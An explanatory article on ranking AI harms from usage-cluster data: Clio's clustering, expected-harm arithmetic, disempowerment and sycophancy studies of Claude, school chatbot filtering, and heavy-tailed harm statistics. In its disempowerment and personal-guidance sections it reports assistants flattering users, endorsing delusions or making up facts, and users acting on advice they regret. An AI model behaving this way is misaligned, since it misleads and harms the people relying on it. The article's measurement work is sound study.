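# Ranking AI Harms from Usage Data: How Common a Use Is and How Much Harm It Does

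## What a usage cluster is and what its share measures

A usage cluster is a group of conversations with an AI assistant that software has grouped by similarity of topic or request. A language model writes a short name for each cluster. Companies that run assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT produce clusters because they have far more conversations than their staff could read, and because those conversations contain private matters. The result is a list of cluster names, each with its percentage of conversations. In the list that Anthropic published in December 2024 for Claude's consumer chat service, "Web and mobile application development" made up a little over 10% of conversations.

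Suppose a safety team receives such a list, with thousands of clusters sorted by size, and has enough people to study perhaps twenty. The largest clusters hold the most conversations, but together they cover less of the total than one might expect. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on the chat service in February, down from 24% in November. The larger problem is that a cluster's share is based on the number of requests, while the team wants to prevent injuries, frauds and deaths.

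### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for its own traffic, in enough detail that an outsider can follow nearly every step.

Clio starts from a sample of conversations. It uses a small, cheap model to summarize each transcript in response to a fixed question, usually what the user's overall request was. The summary is at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. The choice of question matters because summaries of what users want will produce different groups from summaries of how users phrase their prompts. The model can also extract other attributes of each conversation, such as its language or a concern score (a rating from 1 to 5 of how worrying it is).

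A second model then converts each summary into a vector of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so "fix a bug in a web page" is close to "repair a broken site layout" and far from "write a wedding speech".

The grouping itself is the work of k-means, an old and simple algorithm. The analyst chooses a number, k. The algorithm places k centre points among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In symbols, it looks for centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make

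$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where $x_i$ is the vector of conversation $i$. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, including the long ones that wandered over several subjects.

Next, a stronger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a description and a name that should distinguish the first set from the second. In the versions meant for research, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or separate accounts.

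Thousands of cluster names are too many to browse, so the model arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes neighbouring clusters in batches of about 40 and proposes broader headings for them. It then merges duplicate headings, assigns each cluster to one heading and renames the headings to fit the clusters assigned to them. It repeats this until the top level has about as many headings as the analyst wanted. Tamkin and colleagues give an example that groups 100,000 conversations into 1,000 base clusters, 100 middle clusters and 10 top-level clusters, at a cost of about $49.

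The top headings can be very broad. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a public set of chatbot transcripts, it put a question about which concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a question about graphics-card use during model training under the same heading, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". It is hard to see a use for that heading's share.

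The sorting is fairly accurate, at least on the tests Anthropic ran. Reviewers found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right one of twenty categories. The researchers gave Clio those categories, so the result is good evidence that it can sort conversations into a given set, but it doesn't help an analyst decide which categories to use.

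Later studies have mostly used the same method. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first Economic Index used Clio on about a million conversations from seven days. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applied a similar method to ChatGPT users in four countries, with 500 k-means clusters that software then merged into topics.

### Share, prevalence, severity and expected harm

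A cluster's share is the fraction of sampled conversations that fall in it. Prevalence is the fraction of conversations, messages or users that show some property, such as signs of a personal crisis. The property can appear in any cluster, and a prevalence figure means little without knowing which unit it counts. Severity is how much harm results when harm occurs, including how many people it affects, how badly it hurts them and whether it can be undone. Expected harm is the number of conversations multiplied by the chance that one leads to harm and by the mean severity of that harm.

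A rare task can cause more harm than a common one, as this example with invented numbers shows. The households on a street do 1,000 chores in a month. Of these, 300 are chopping vegetables and 5 are clearing gutters from a ladder, so the shares are 30% and 0.5%. One chopping session in 100 ends in a cut finger, with a severity of 1, and one gutter job in 50 ends in a bad fall, with a severity of 100. Chopping then causes 300 × 1/100 × 1 = 3 units of expected harm, and clearing gutters causes 5 × 1/50 × 100 = 10, which is more than three times the harm with one sixtieth of the share.

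Now suppose that people do 20 of the 1,000 chores after a few drinks. The prevalence of drinking is then 2% of chores. If those 20 chores belong to 20 different households, the prevalence is also 20% of households. Both figures are correct, but quoting either one without its unit can mislead readers.

### The same traffic can give different shares

A share looks like a plain measurement, but several choices go into it before anyone has thought about harm at all.

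One is the unit of sampling. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods. In one, they drew conversations at random, so that a short conversation and a long one had the same chance of selection. In the other, they drew individual replies by Claude at random and then kept one copy of each conversation those replies came from. A conversation with many replies has many chances to enter the second kind of sample. If each reply has probability p of selection, a conversation with n replies enters with probability

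$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is close to np when p is small.

Suppose 90 of 100 conversations have 2 replies each and the other 10 have 20 each. Sampling by conversation gives the long ones a share of 10%. Sampling by reply, and counting each conversation only once, gives them about 50% if the sample includes 1% of replies and about a third if it includes 10%. Their share returns to 10% only when the sample includes every reply. Tamkin and colleagues sampled by conversation for their list of top uses and by reply for their comparison between languages, so percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

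The effect is milder in ordinary chat than in this example. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 3.13 turns for conversations about health and self-care and 2.57 for personal writing. Sampling replies sparsely would therefore inflate the share of health conversations by roughly a fifth relative to personal writing. Weighting by tokens, the units of text a model processes, has a larger effect. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Under token weighting, one conversation about building an app would therefore count as much as about fifteen explanations.

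A cluster's share also depends on when the conversations were sampled. In the same report, personal use made up around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions on April 14 were at eight times their level on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used a single seven-day sample, and a sample from mid-April would make a tax cluster look several times its usual size.

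A topic's share also depends on which conversations are left out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* excluded conversations that fitted no topic, typically very short, off-topic or multilingual ones, from its topic analyses. This is reasonable, but it shrinks the denominator. A topic with 50 conversations out of 1,000 has a share of 5%, which rises to 6.25% if the analyst drops 200 unassigned conversations. Comparisons across companies are even less exact, because OpenAI's main usage study counted ChatGPT messages, while Anthropic counts Claude conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares the two, warns against treating any single collection as generic "AI use".

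The number of clusters, k, probably affects a ranking more than any other choice. Tamkin and colleagues do not think the data contains ready-made groups for k-means to find. They describe conversations as "fundamentally a continuous manifold", meaning that topics shade into one another, so the borders between clusters depend on k. They keep their values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster. Outside readers therefore cannot know how finely Anthropic has divided its data.

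Statistical tests for the right number of clusters often disagree. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (2026) applied several to 203 records of students working with an AI tutor. One test gave six groups when the researchers allowed up to six, and eight when they allowed up to twelve. Another gave ten and a third gave two. A million conversations would give steadier answers than this tiny dataset, but more data will not create gaps between topics that have none. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) avoid k-means in *CALLIOPE*, a Google system in which a language model sorts conversations without vectors, but they still call the quality of a set of topics "inherently subjective".

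The number of clusters, k, can change where a use ranks by share. Suppose 60,000 of a million conversations are health questions. They form one cluster of 6% when k is small, but split into three clusters of 2% each when k is larger.

| Place | Health as one cluster | Health as three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debug code, 8% | Debug code, 8% |
| 2 | Answer health questions, 6% | Draft work emails, 4% |
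| 3 | Draft work emails, 4% | Write speeches, 3% |
| 4 | Write speeches, 3% | Explain symptoms, 2% |
| 5 | | Interpret test results, 2% |
| 6 | | Advise on medicine doses, 2% |

A team with time to study only three clusters would study health in the first case and wedding speeches in the second, even though the same users asked the same things in both.

Published shares also change with how broadly uses are grouped. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports a health and wellness cluster with a share of 9.2% in Brazil and 8.0% in India. It also groups its clusters into ten broad themes, and at that level health has a share of 17.3% in Brazil and 10.1% in India. The gap between the two countries is therefore 1.2 percentage points at the cluster level and 7.2 at the theme level.

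Clio does not guarantee that its clusters are distinct, and Tamkin and colleagues note that several may describe the same behaviour. Someone reading a cluster list for harm should therefore first add up the shares of all clusters that concern the same danger, even if their names differ.

### What a share leaves out

Once these choices are fixed, a share measures how often people asked for something. This is close to what a safety team needs to find coordinated abuse. Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the repetition led investigators to a network of coordinated accounts, which they removed. For most other harms, the team needs information that a count of requests doesn't include.

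A cluster's share does not measure whether the assistant helped. Clio groups conversations by request, so a request that Claude refused can sit in the same cluster as one that it answered in full. One of the sample summaries in Clio's instructions describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and got a refusal. A thousand such refusals would have the same share as a thousand working recipes. Analysts can colour the clusters by refusal rate, but that requires a separate measurement. The quality of the answers also has to be measured separately. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) added an estimate of how successful Claude was, made by asking a model further questions about each transcript.

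A share also doesn't measure what happened after the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio analyses patterns within conversations, "not how these conversations translate into real-world actions or impacts". A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take neither, call a pharmacist, or take both and end up in hospital. The transcript is often identical in all three cases. Intent is nearly as hard to determine, since a novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words.

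A conversation about hairstyles and one about a lethal dose each add one to their cluster's count, so the sorted list doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcome in each cluster could be.

Anthropic has also run into the limits of transcripts in its economic research. It writes in its June report that "usage data only carries so much information", and it has begun to survey users, linking the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage records. But the survey covers jobs, pay and skills, so it does little to help a team find out who was harmed.

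## From a cluster's share to its expected harm

An analyst who wants to turn a cluster's share into an estimate of harm needs two more numbers, and neither is in the cluster list. The calculation is the one used for the household chores, written in symbols:

$$H = N \times p \times q \times s$$

N is the number of conversations in the period, p is the cluster's share, q is the chance that a conversation in the cluster leads to harm the assistant contributed to, and s is the mean severity of that harm. The expected harm, H, is in the same unit as s. If a severity of 1 stands for a minor setback, an H of 500 is equivalent to 500 minor setbacks.

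Every cluster in a period has the same N, so N doesn't affect their order. It matters when a team compares two products, because all else equal, the one with ten times the traffic does ten times the harm. Expected harm also adds up across clusters. If k-means splits health questions into three clusters, each gets part of H and the total stays the same.

### The chance of harm

The chance q is itself a product:

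$$q = a \times d, \qquad d = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{help}) - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no help})$$

Here a is the chance that the assistant gives a response that could do damage. This means writing the spam when someone requests it, or giving a person in distress a bad answer, such as agreeing with a frightening false belief. The variable d is how much that response raises the chance of harm.

The subtraction removes harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people come to harm after an assistant answers their question, and 28 of 1,000 similar people come to harm without an answer. Then d is 0.2%, and an analyst who attributed all 30 cases to the assistant would overstate the harm it caused by a factor of 15.

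A company can lower a by training its model to refuse or to answer better. It has much less influence over d, which depends on whether people could get the same help elsewhere and what other obstacles they face. If the assistant refuses a request 99 times in 100, and helping would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, then q is 1 in 100,000. If the model stopped refusing, q would rise a hundredfold, but the cluster's share would not change.

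The added chance can also be negative, since good advice prevents injuries. The analyst should then estimate the effects of good and bad answers separately, because a cluster's average effect can be zero even when some people are harmed.

Transcripts are a reasonable source for a, since a model can read them and judge whether the assistant helped. They contain much less evidence about d. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) notes that transcripts can't be used to measure whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Estimates of d have to come from trials, records of real cases or expert judgement, and they can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

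### Five invented clusters

The table below applies the formula to one million conversations. All of its numbers are invented.

| Cluster | Share (p) | Chance of harm (q) | Mean severity (s) | Harm per conversation (q × s) | Expected harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework completion | 8% | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 8,000 |
| Relationship advice | 3% | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| Spam writing | 1% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
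| Personal crisis | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50,000 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Request for serious help with a mass-casualty weapon | one conversation | 1 in 100,000 | 10 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the homework cluster, 8,000 of the 80,000 conversations lead to harm, perhaps because a pupil learns less than they would have alone. In the crisis cluster, 5 of the 1,000 conversations lead to harm, but together those 5 account for about 31 times as much harm as the 8,000 homework conversations.

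The order by expected harm is nearly the reverse of the order by share. Homework drops from first to last, and personal crisis rises from fourth to first. The single weapon request ranks second, with more expected harm than the 120,000 conversations about homework, relationships and spam combined.

Parts of this order are reliable even though q and s are so uncertain. A chance can't exceed 1, so even if every homework conversation did harm, that cluster's H would be only 80,000, which would put it third. If the estimate of q for personal crisis were ten times too high, that cluster's H would be 25,000, and it would still come second.

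The weapon row's rank is far less certain. Nobody can observe a chance of 1 in 100,000 directly, so a tenfold error in either direction is quite possible. If the true q is 1 in 10,000, H is a million and the row comes first by a wide margin. If it is 1 in a million, H is 10,000 and the row ties for third with spam. The H of 100,000 is also an average of two very different outcomes, no harm at all and a catastrophe of 10 billion. An analyst should report H for such a row as a range, here from 10,000 to a million, rather than as a single number.

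### When share is a good guide

In the invented example, share is a bad guide to harm because harm per conversation varies so much, from 0.1 to 100,000. With less variation, share would do better. Logarithms make it possible to work out how much better, because they turn the formula's multiplication into addition:

$$\log H = \log N + \log p + \log (qs)$$

These logarithms are base 10, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. N is the same for every cluster, so differences in log H between clusters come only from X + Y, where X is log p and Y is log(qs), the logarithm of harm per conversation.

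Suppose X has a standard deviation of 1 and Y has a standard deviation of 2. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. About two thirds of clusters would therefore have a share within a factor of 10 of the typical share, and about two thirds would have a harm per conversation within a factor of 100 of the typical harm. These standard deviations are assumptions, but a factor of 100 is plausible for a list that includes both wedding speeches and suicidal crises.

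The question is how much of the variation in log H share explains. The answer is the square of the correlation between X and X + Y. With ρ for the correlation between X and Y, the standard rules for sums give

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y)=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,X+Y)=\sigma_X^2+\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so

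$$R^2=\frac{(\sigma_X^2+\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y)^2}{\sigma_X^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X+Y)}=\frac{(\sigma_X+\rho\,\sigma_Y)^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}$$

If share and harm per conversation are independent, ρ is 0 and R² is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which is a weak relationship. If both logarithms also follow a bell curve, the larger of two randomly chosen clusters has the higher expected harm about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

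If the correlation is −0.5, the top of the fraction is (1 − 0.5 × 2)² = 0, so share explains none of the variation in expected harm. With these spreads, a cluster with ten times the share then typically has one tenth of the harm per conversation, and the two differences cancel. If the correlation is below −0.5, larger clusters tend to have less expected harm. The five invented clusters are an extreme example, with a correlation of about −0.98.

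We might expect how common a use is and how much harm it does to be somewhat negatively correlated in real traffic, because the most common requests are routine ones, such as fixing code and drafting emails. Few people ever want to build a weapon, and few are in an acute crisis on a given day. But rare topics can be harmless too, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation across a full list of clusters, because that would require q and s for each one.

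Share is useful for comparing clusters with similar harm per conversation. If harm per conversation typically varies by only a factor of two, the standard deviation of Y is about 0.3, and share explains 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%, of the variation. If physics homework has three times the share of geography homework, it probably does about three times the harm. Share can't be used to compare either of them with medicine doses, because the harm per conversation is too different.

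### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Few real datasets give both a share and a rate of trouble for the same topics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published both in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer chat service. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a person's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions go against their values.

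A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as plain coding help, and kept about 110,000. A stronger model then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

The scale for reality distortion starts with an assistant that gives accurate information. A mild case might be one where it lets a mistaken statistic pass, and a moderate one where it endorses a questionable belief. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes up facts. Value judgment distortion is severe when the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant, and action distortion is severe when the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Anthropic gives these approximate frequencies in its summary of the study:

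| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential is the most common severe form, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many of these conversations end badly and how bad the outcomes are.

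Even the order of the three forms depends on how severity is weighted. Action distortion has about twice as many moderate cases as reality distortion but less than a quarter as many severe ones. Action distortion is therefore the larger problem if one severe case counts as much as fewer than about eight moderate ones, and reality distortion is larger if it counts as much as more than eight. The labels "moderate" and "severe" don't specify this weight, so an analyst has to choose it.

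Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the transcripts that the potential had become real. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it in 0.018%. They found no such cases for value judgments. The first figure is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, while the second is only about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Part of this gap arises because a user only had to state a false belief to be included in the first count, but had to both act and regret it to be included in the second. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message they sent may never tell Claude.

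User ratings would be a poor substitute for these counts. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave more positive ratings than average, presumably because they still held the beliefs.

#### Rate times share

For each topic area, Sharma and colleagues report the share of conversations and the rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind. Software development makes up about 40% of use, with a rate below 1%. Relationships and lifestyle has the highest rate, about 8% in the paper's text and 9.5% in Anthropic's description of the same chart. The table uses Anthropic's description because it covers every area. Multiplying share by rate gives the number of flagged conversations per million.

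| Area | Share | Rate | Flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | under 8% | 9.5% | under 7,600 |
| Society and culture | under 8% | 6.2% | under 5,000 |
| Healthcare and wellness | under 8% | 5.6% | under 4,500 |
| Legal and government | under 8% | 3% | under 2,400 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% | about 3,100 |
| Creative arts | 14% | under 1% | under 1,400 |
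| Education and career | 38% | under 1% | under 3,800 |
| Entertainment and media | under 8% | under 1% | under 800 |
| Other | under 8% | under 1% | under 800 |
| Science and technology | 17% | under 1% | under 1,700 |
| Software development | 40% | near 0% | under 4,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so a conversation can apparently belong to several areas, and adding up the last column would give a misleading total. Many entries are only upper limits. The limit for software assumes a rate of 1%, and the true number is probably far lower.

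The researchers flagged legal and government conversations at two and a half times the rate of business and finance conversations, but flagged fewer of them in total. Business conversations make up between a sixth and just over a third of all flagged conversations, although a reader who looked only at rates would skip them. The relationships category would pass business and rank first if its share of usage were above 3.3%, which the published figures allow but do not confirm.

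Anthropic's study of personal guidance contains a clearer case. The researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users too much, in about 38,000 conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. But relationships made up 12% of all the conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were 3% of the total, or about 1,100. Spirituality would have needed a share of nearly 8% to match that number, and its share was smaller. Anthropic chose relationships for its training work because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations.

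Sharma and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between share and risk across these broad areas. This is weak support for a negative correlation because there are only eleven areas, two of the small ones have low rates, and each area averages over many different requests. The rates also leave out severity.

A topic's rate can also change over time. In about 14 months of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of disempowerment potential in mental health conversations tended to be higher in months when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. In software development, the rate tended to be lower when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of −0.92. Changes in which users chose to give feedback could explain much of this. But if a topic's share and rate do rise together, its expected harm grows faster than either. For example, if both rise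 by half, expected harm rises to 2.25 times its earlier level.

The screening step limits the study's use for ranking all harms. It removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, including requests for dangerous or illegal content, reasonably enough, because an assistant should not empower people to do harm. The weapon request in the invented example would not appear in these data, and the spam probably wouldn't either. The near-zero rate for software development means that coding help rarely distorts anyone's beliefs or choices, but it doesn't measure how often people use Claude to write malware.

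The ratings also contain errors. In a test on rated conversations, the screening model wrongly removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe ratings. The stronger model agreed exactly with a human reviewer in 74% of 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. The ratings are accurate enough to show that relationships has a much higher rate than software, but not to distinguish 5.6% from 6.2%.

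### Chatbots on school devices

Data from American schools show the same contrast between common and serious problems. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,312 school districts between December 2025 and February 2026. Securly sells schools web filters and monitoring software, including the filter that produced these numbers, so it gains if schools worry about what students do with AI. Klein (2026) notes in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* that the sample includes only Securly's customers and so is not nationally representative.

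The filter deflected about 20% of the conversations, meaning it blocked or redirected at least one request because of the district's rules. Of these conversations, 95% were attempts to have a chatbot do schoolwork, 2% involved games, and 3% involved sexual content, firearms, gambling, drugs or hate. Each district sets its own rules, so the 20% measures how often students ran into a policy. A district that let chatbots do homework would have far fewer deflections and possibly more harm.

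A separate Securly product flagged 24,174 prompts as possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Securly reports this as about 2% of prompts, but it seems to have divided the flagged prompts by the number of conversations (1,196,304), which gives 2.0%. A conversation can contain many prompts, so the true share of prompts would be lower. However, only some of the districts use the flagging product, so the rate within those districts must be higher than the rate across all of them.

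Deflected schoolwork conversations outnumber flagged prompts by about nine to one. With the invented values from the five-cluster example, a homework conversation has an expected harm of 0.1 and a personal crisis has 250. The roughly 228,000 schoolwork conversations would total about 22,800 units of harm. It would take 91 genuine crises to equal that, so the flagged prompts would do more harm than all the schoolwork even if only one in 265 were a genuine crisis. The harm from schoolwork should be lower still, because the filter refused many of those requests, which reduces a.

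It is unknown how many flags are genuine. Klein reports that Securly flagged 2% of AI interactions but only 0.4% of internet searches. Securly's chief executive told her that it was too early to explain the difference, and that the company had refined its search system for many years but its work on AI was brand new. False alarms could therefore explain some of the gap, though students may also tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine.

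The pattern held in Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), which extends the count to mid-April. In that data, 22% of conversations were deflected, 93% of those for schoolwork, and 47,429 prompts were flagged. Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT as the most used chatbot, with 39% of conversations against 37%, but ChatGPT still had three and a half times as many flags as Gemini. Securly's own chatbot had 19% of conversations and under 2% of flags. This doesn't show that it is the safest product, because students may use a school's chatbot mainly for class tasks, and the districts that flag prompts may favour different chatbots from those that don't.

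A flag also doesn't mean that a chatbot contributed to harm. Klein describes one student who asked a chatbot how to commit suicide, and another who asked for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Both requests are signs of a crisis and belong in the count. But answering the first could have contributed to a death, while helping with the email probably made the second student safer.

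## When a few cases carry most of the harm

The expected-harm formula uses a mean severity, s, which we can estimate by averaging past cases. Averaging works well when no case is much larger than the rest, but badly for harms with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total.

Human height is thin-tailed, and even the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was less than twice as tall as the average man. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine a United States in which heights have about the same average but a heavy-tailed distribution. This country would have 180 million people 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 as tall as a giraffe and one as tall as the Empire State Building. A researcher who measured a few hundred of these people would almost certainly miss the giants and so underestimate the average.

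### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible severity, the chance that a case has a severity X above some value x is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The number α is the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly the chance of a case larger than x falls as x grows. Doubling x divides that chance by four if α is 2, but only by two if α is 1. A spreadsheet can generate such values by drawing random numbers U between 0 and 1 and calculating $m\,U^{-1/\alpha}$.

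When α is above 1, the mean severity is αm/(α − 1). The worst fraction f of cases lie above a threshold t for which (m/t)^α = f, so t = m f^(−1/α). Cases above t again follow a Pareto distribution with the same index, but with t as the smallest value, so their mean is αt/(α − 1). Their share of all harm is f times their mean, divided by the overall mean:

$$f\times\frac{t}{m}=f^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The table sets m to 1.

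| Tail index | Median severity | Mean severity | Share of harm in the worst 1% of cases | Share in the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% | 1% |

The median hardly changes between the rows, so a team can learn little about the tail from typical cases. With an index of 1.1, the team could review 99% of all cases and still miss two thirds of the harm.

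When the index α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the share formula no longer applies. If α is exactly 1, cases with severities from 1 to 10 add 2.3 to the mean, cases from 10 to 100 add another 2.3, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that such distributions are not unusual. For example, dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 produces one.

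Any sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to keep rising as the sample grows. With an index of 0.7, the total harm in n cases grows roughly as n^(1/0.7), so a team that collects ten times as many cases will typically find an average about 2.7 times as high.

### Why the average of past cases is usually too low

Suppose a team has records of 1,000 harmful cases from a distribution with an index of 1.1 and a smallest severity of 1. The true mean severity is 11. On average, one case in 1,000 has a severity above 534, and these cases account for 53% of all harm. But about 37% of samples of this size contain no such case, and the mean severity in those samples is about 5. Across all samples of 1,000 cases, the median of the sample means is about 6.

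For large samples, the chance that the average is too low is 1/α, which is 91% for an index of 1.1 and 67% for an index of 1.5. The remaining samples include an enormous case and overshoot by so much that the errors cancel out over many samples. The sample average is therefore unbiased, but that doesn't help a team that has only one sample.

More data helps slowly. The largest of n cases typically has a severity of around m n^(1/α). Whether a case of that size turns up changes the average by about that amount divided by n, so for an index between 1 and 2 the error shrinks roughly as

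$$n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

To halve the error, the team has to multiply its data by 2^(α/(α − 1)). That is a factor of 8 when the index α is 1.5 and 2,048 when it is 1.1, compared with 4 for a thin-tailed harm. At an index of 1.1, the team with 1,000 cases would need about two million.

It can often do better by estimating α from the largest cases and calculating the mean from that. Chen and Wang describe the usual tool, the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest severities, from X₁ down to X_k:

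$$\hat\alpha=\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln X_j-\ln X_k\right)^{-1}$$

If the four largest severities are 80, 40, 20 and 10, their natural logarithms exceed that of the smallest by 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. These average 1.04, so the estimate is 1/1.04, or 0.96. A common variant divides the sum by k − 1 instead of k, which gives an estimate of 0.72.

Four cases are far too few to estimate the index α. The standard error is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of largest cases used, so estimating α to within about 10% takes around 100 of them. Chen and Wang's rough guide is to set k at 1% to 5% of the sample, so the team would need 2,000 to 10,000 harmful cases in all. Even then, the mean may be very uncertain. If the estimate of α is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.11, the mean is 5.8 at one standard error above the estimate (1.21) and infinite at one standard error below it (0.99).

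### What a quiet year shows

A cluster with 1,000 harmful cases a year and the same index of 1.1 would have no case with a severity above 534 in about 37% of years. The average severity can easily fall by chance from 15 one year to 5 the next, and the team might credit the drop to its new safety training.

In the data Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analyze in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at that average rate, the chance of a 60-year gap is about 52%. The decades since the Second World War are therefore weak evidence that humanity has become more peaceful, though some writers cite them for that claim. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data don't show whether war has declined.

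A quiet year provides some information. The number of harmful cases and their median severity are reliable with 1,000 cases, so a drop in either probably means that ordinary harm has become less common or less serious. A quiet year also makes a high rate of severe cases unlikely, since a cluster that averaged five cases a year above 534 would have less than a 1% chance of a year with none. But the team can't tell from one year whether severe cases have become half as common. The chance of a quiet year is 37% if they occur once a year on average, and 61% if they occur once every two years.

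### Terrorism, war, epidemics and business losses

Statisticians have fitted a tail index, α, to several harms with long records, but their papers report it using different conventions that are easy to confuse. Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so their 2.38 for deaths in terrorist attacks means an index of 1.38. Cirillo and Taleb report ξ, which is 1/α, for wars and, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), for epidemics. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) reports α itself for data breaches. So does Chen and Wang's summary of Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, a study of banks' losses from problems such as fraud and system faults.

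| Harm | Data | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2006, fitted from 12 deaths up | 1.38 |
| Deaths in wars | 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, fitted above 25,000 deaths | 0.67 |
| Deaths in epidemics | 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, fitted above 200,000 deaths | 0.62 |
| Personal identities lost in data breaches | Breaches before 2008 | 0.7 |
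| Bank operational losses | More than 47,000 losses at 89 banks, in eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Terrorism has the thinnest tail of the three causes of death, but its deaths are still spread very unevenly across attacks. The database lists 9,101 attacks, and the one on New York on 11 September 2001 caused about 7% of all the deaths. The index of 1.38, and therefore the share formula, applies only to the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths.

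The result for wars is fairly robust. Cirillo and Taleb ran 100,000 trials, each time randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above their threshold, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. The result for epidemics is weaker because only 25 are above the threshold. The estimate of ξ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the index ranges from about 0.4 to 1.7 within two standard errors. This fit alone doesn't rule out a finite mean, although the epidemics vary hugely in size, with an average of 4.9 million deaths and a median of 76,000.

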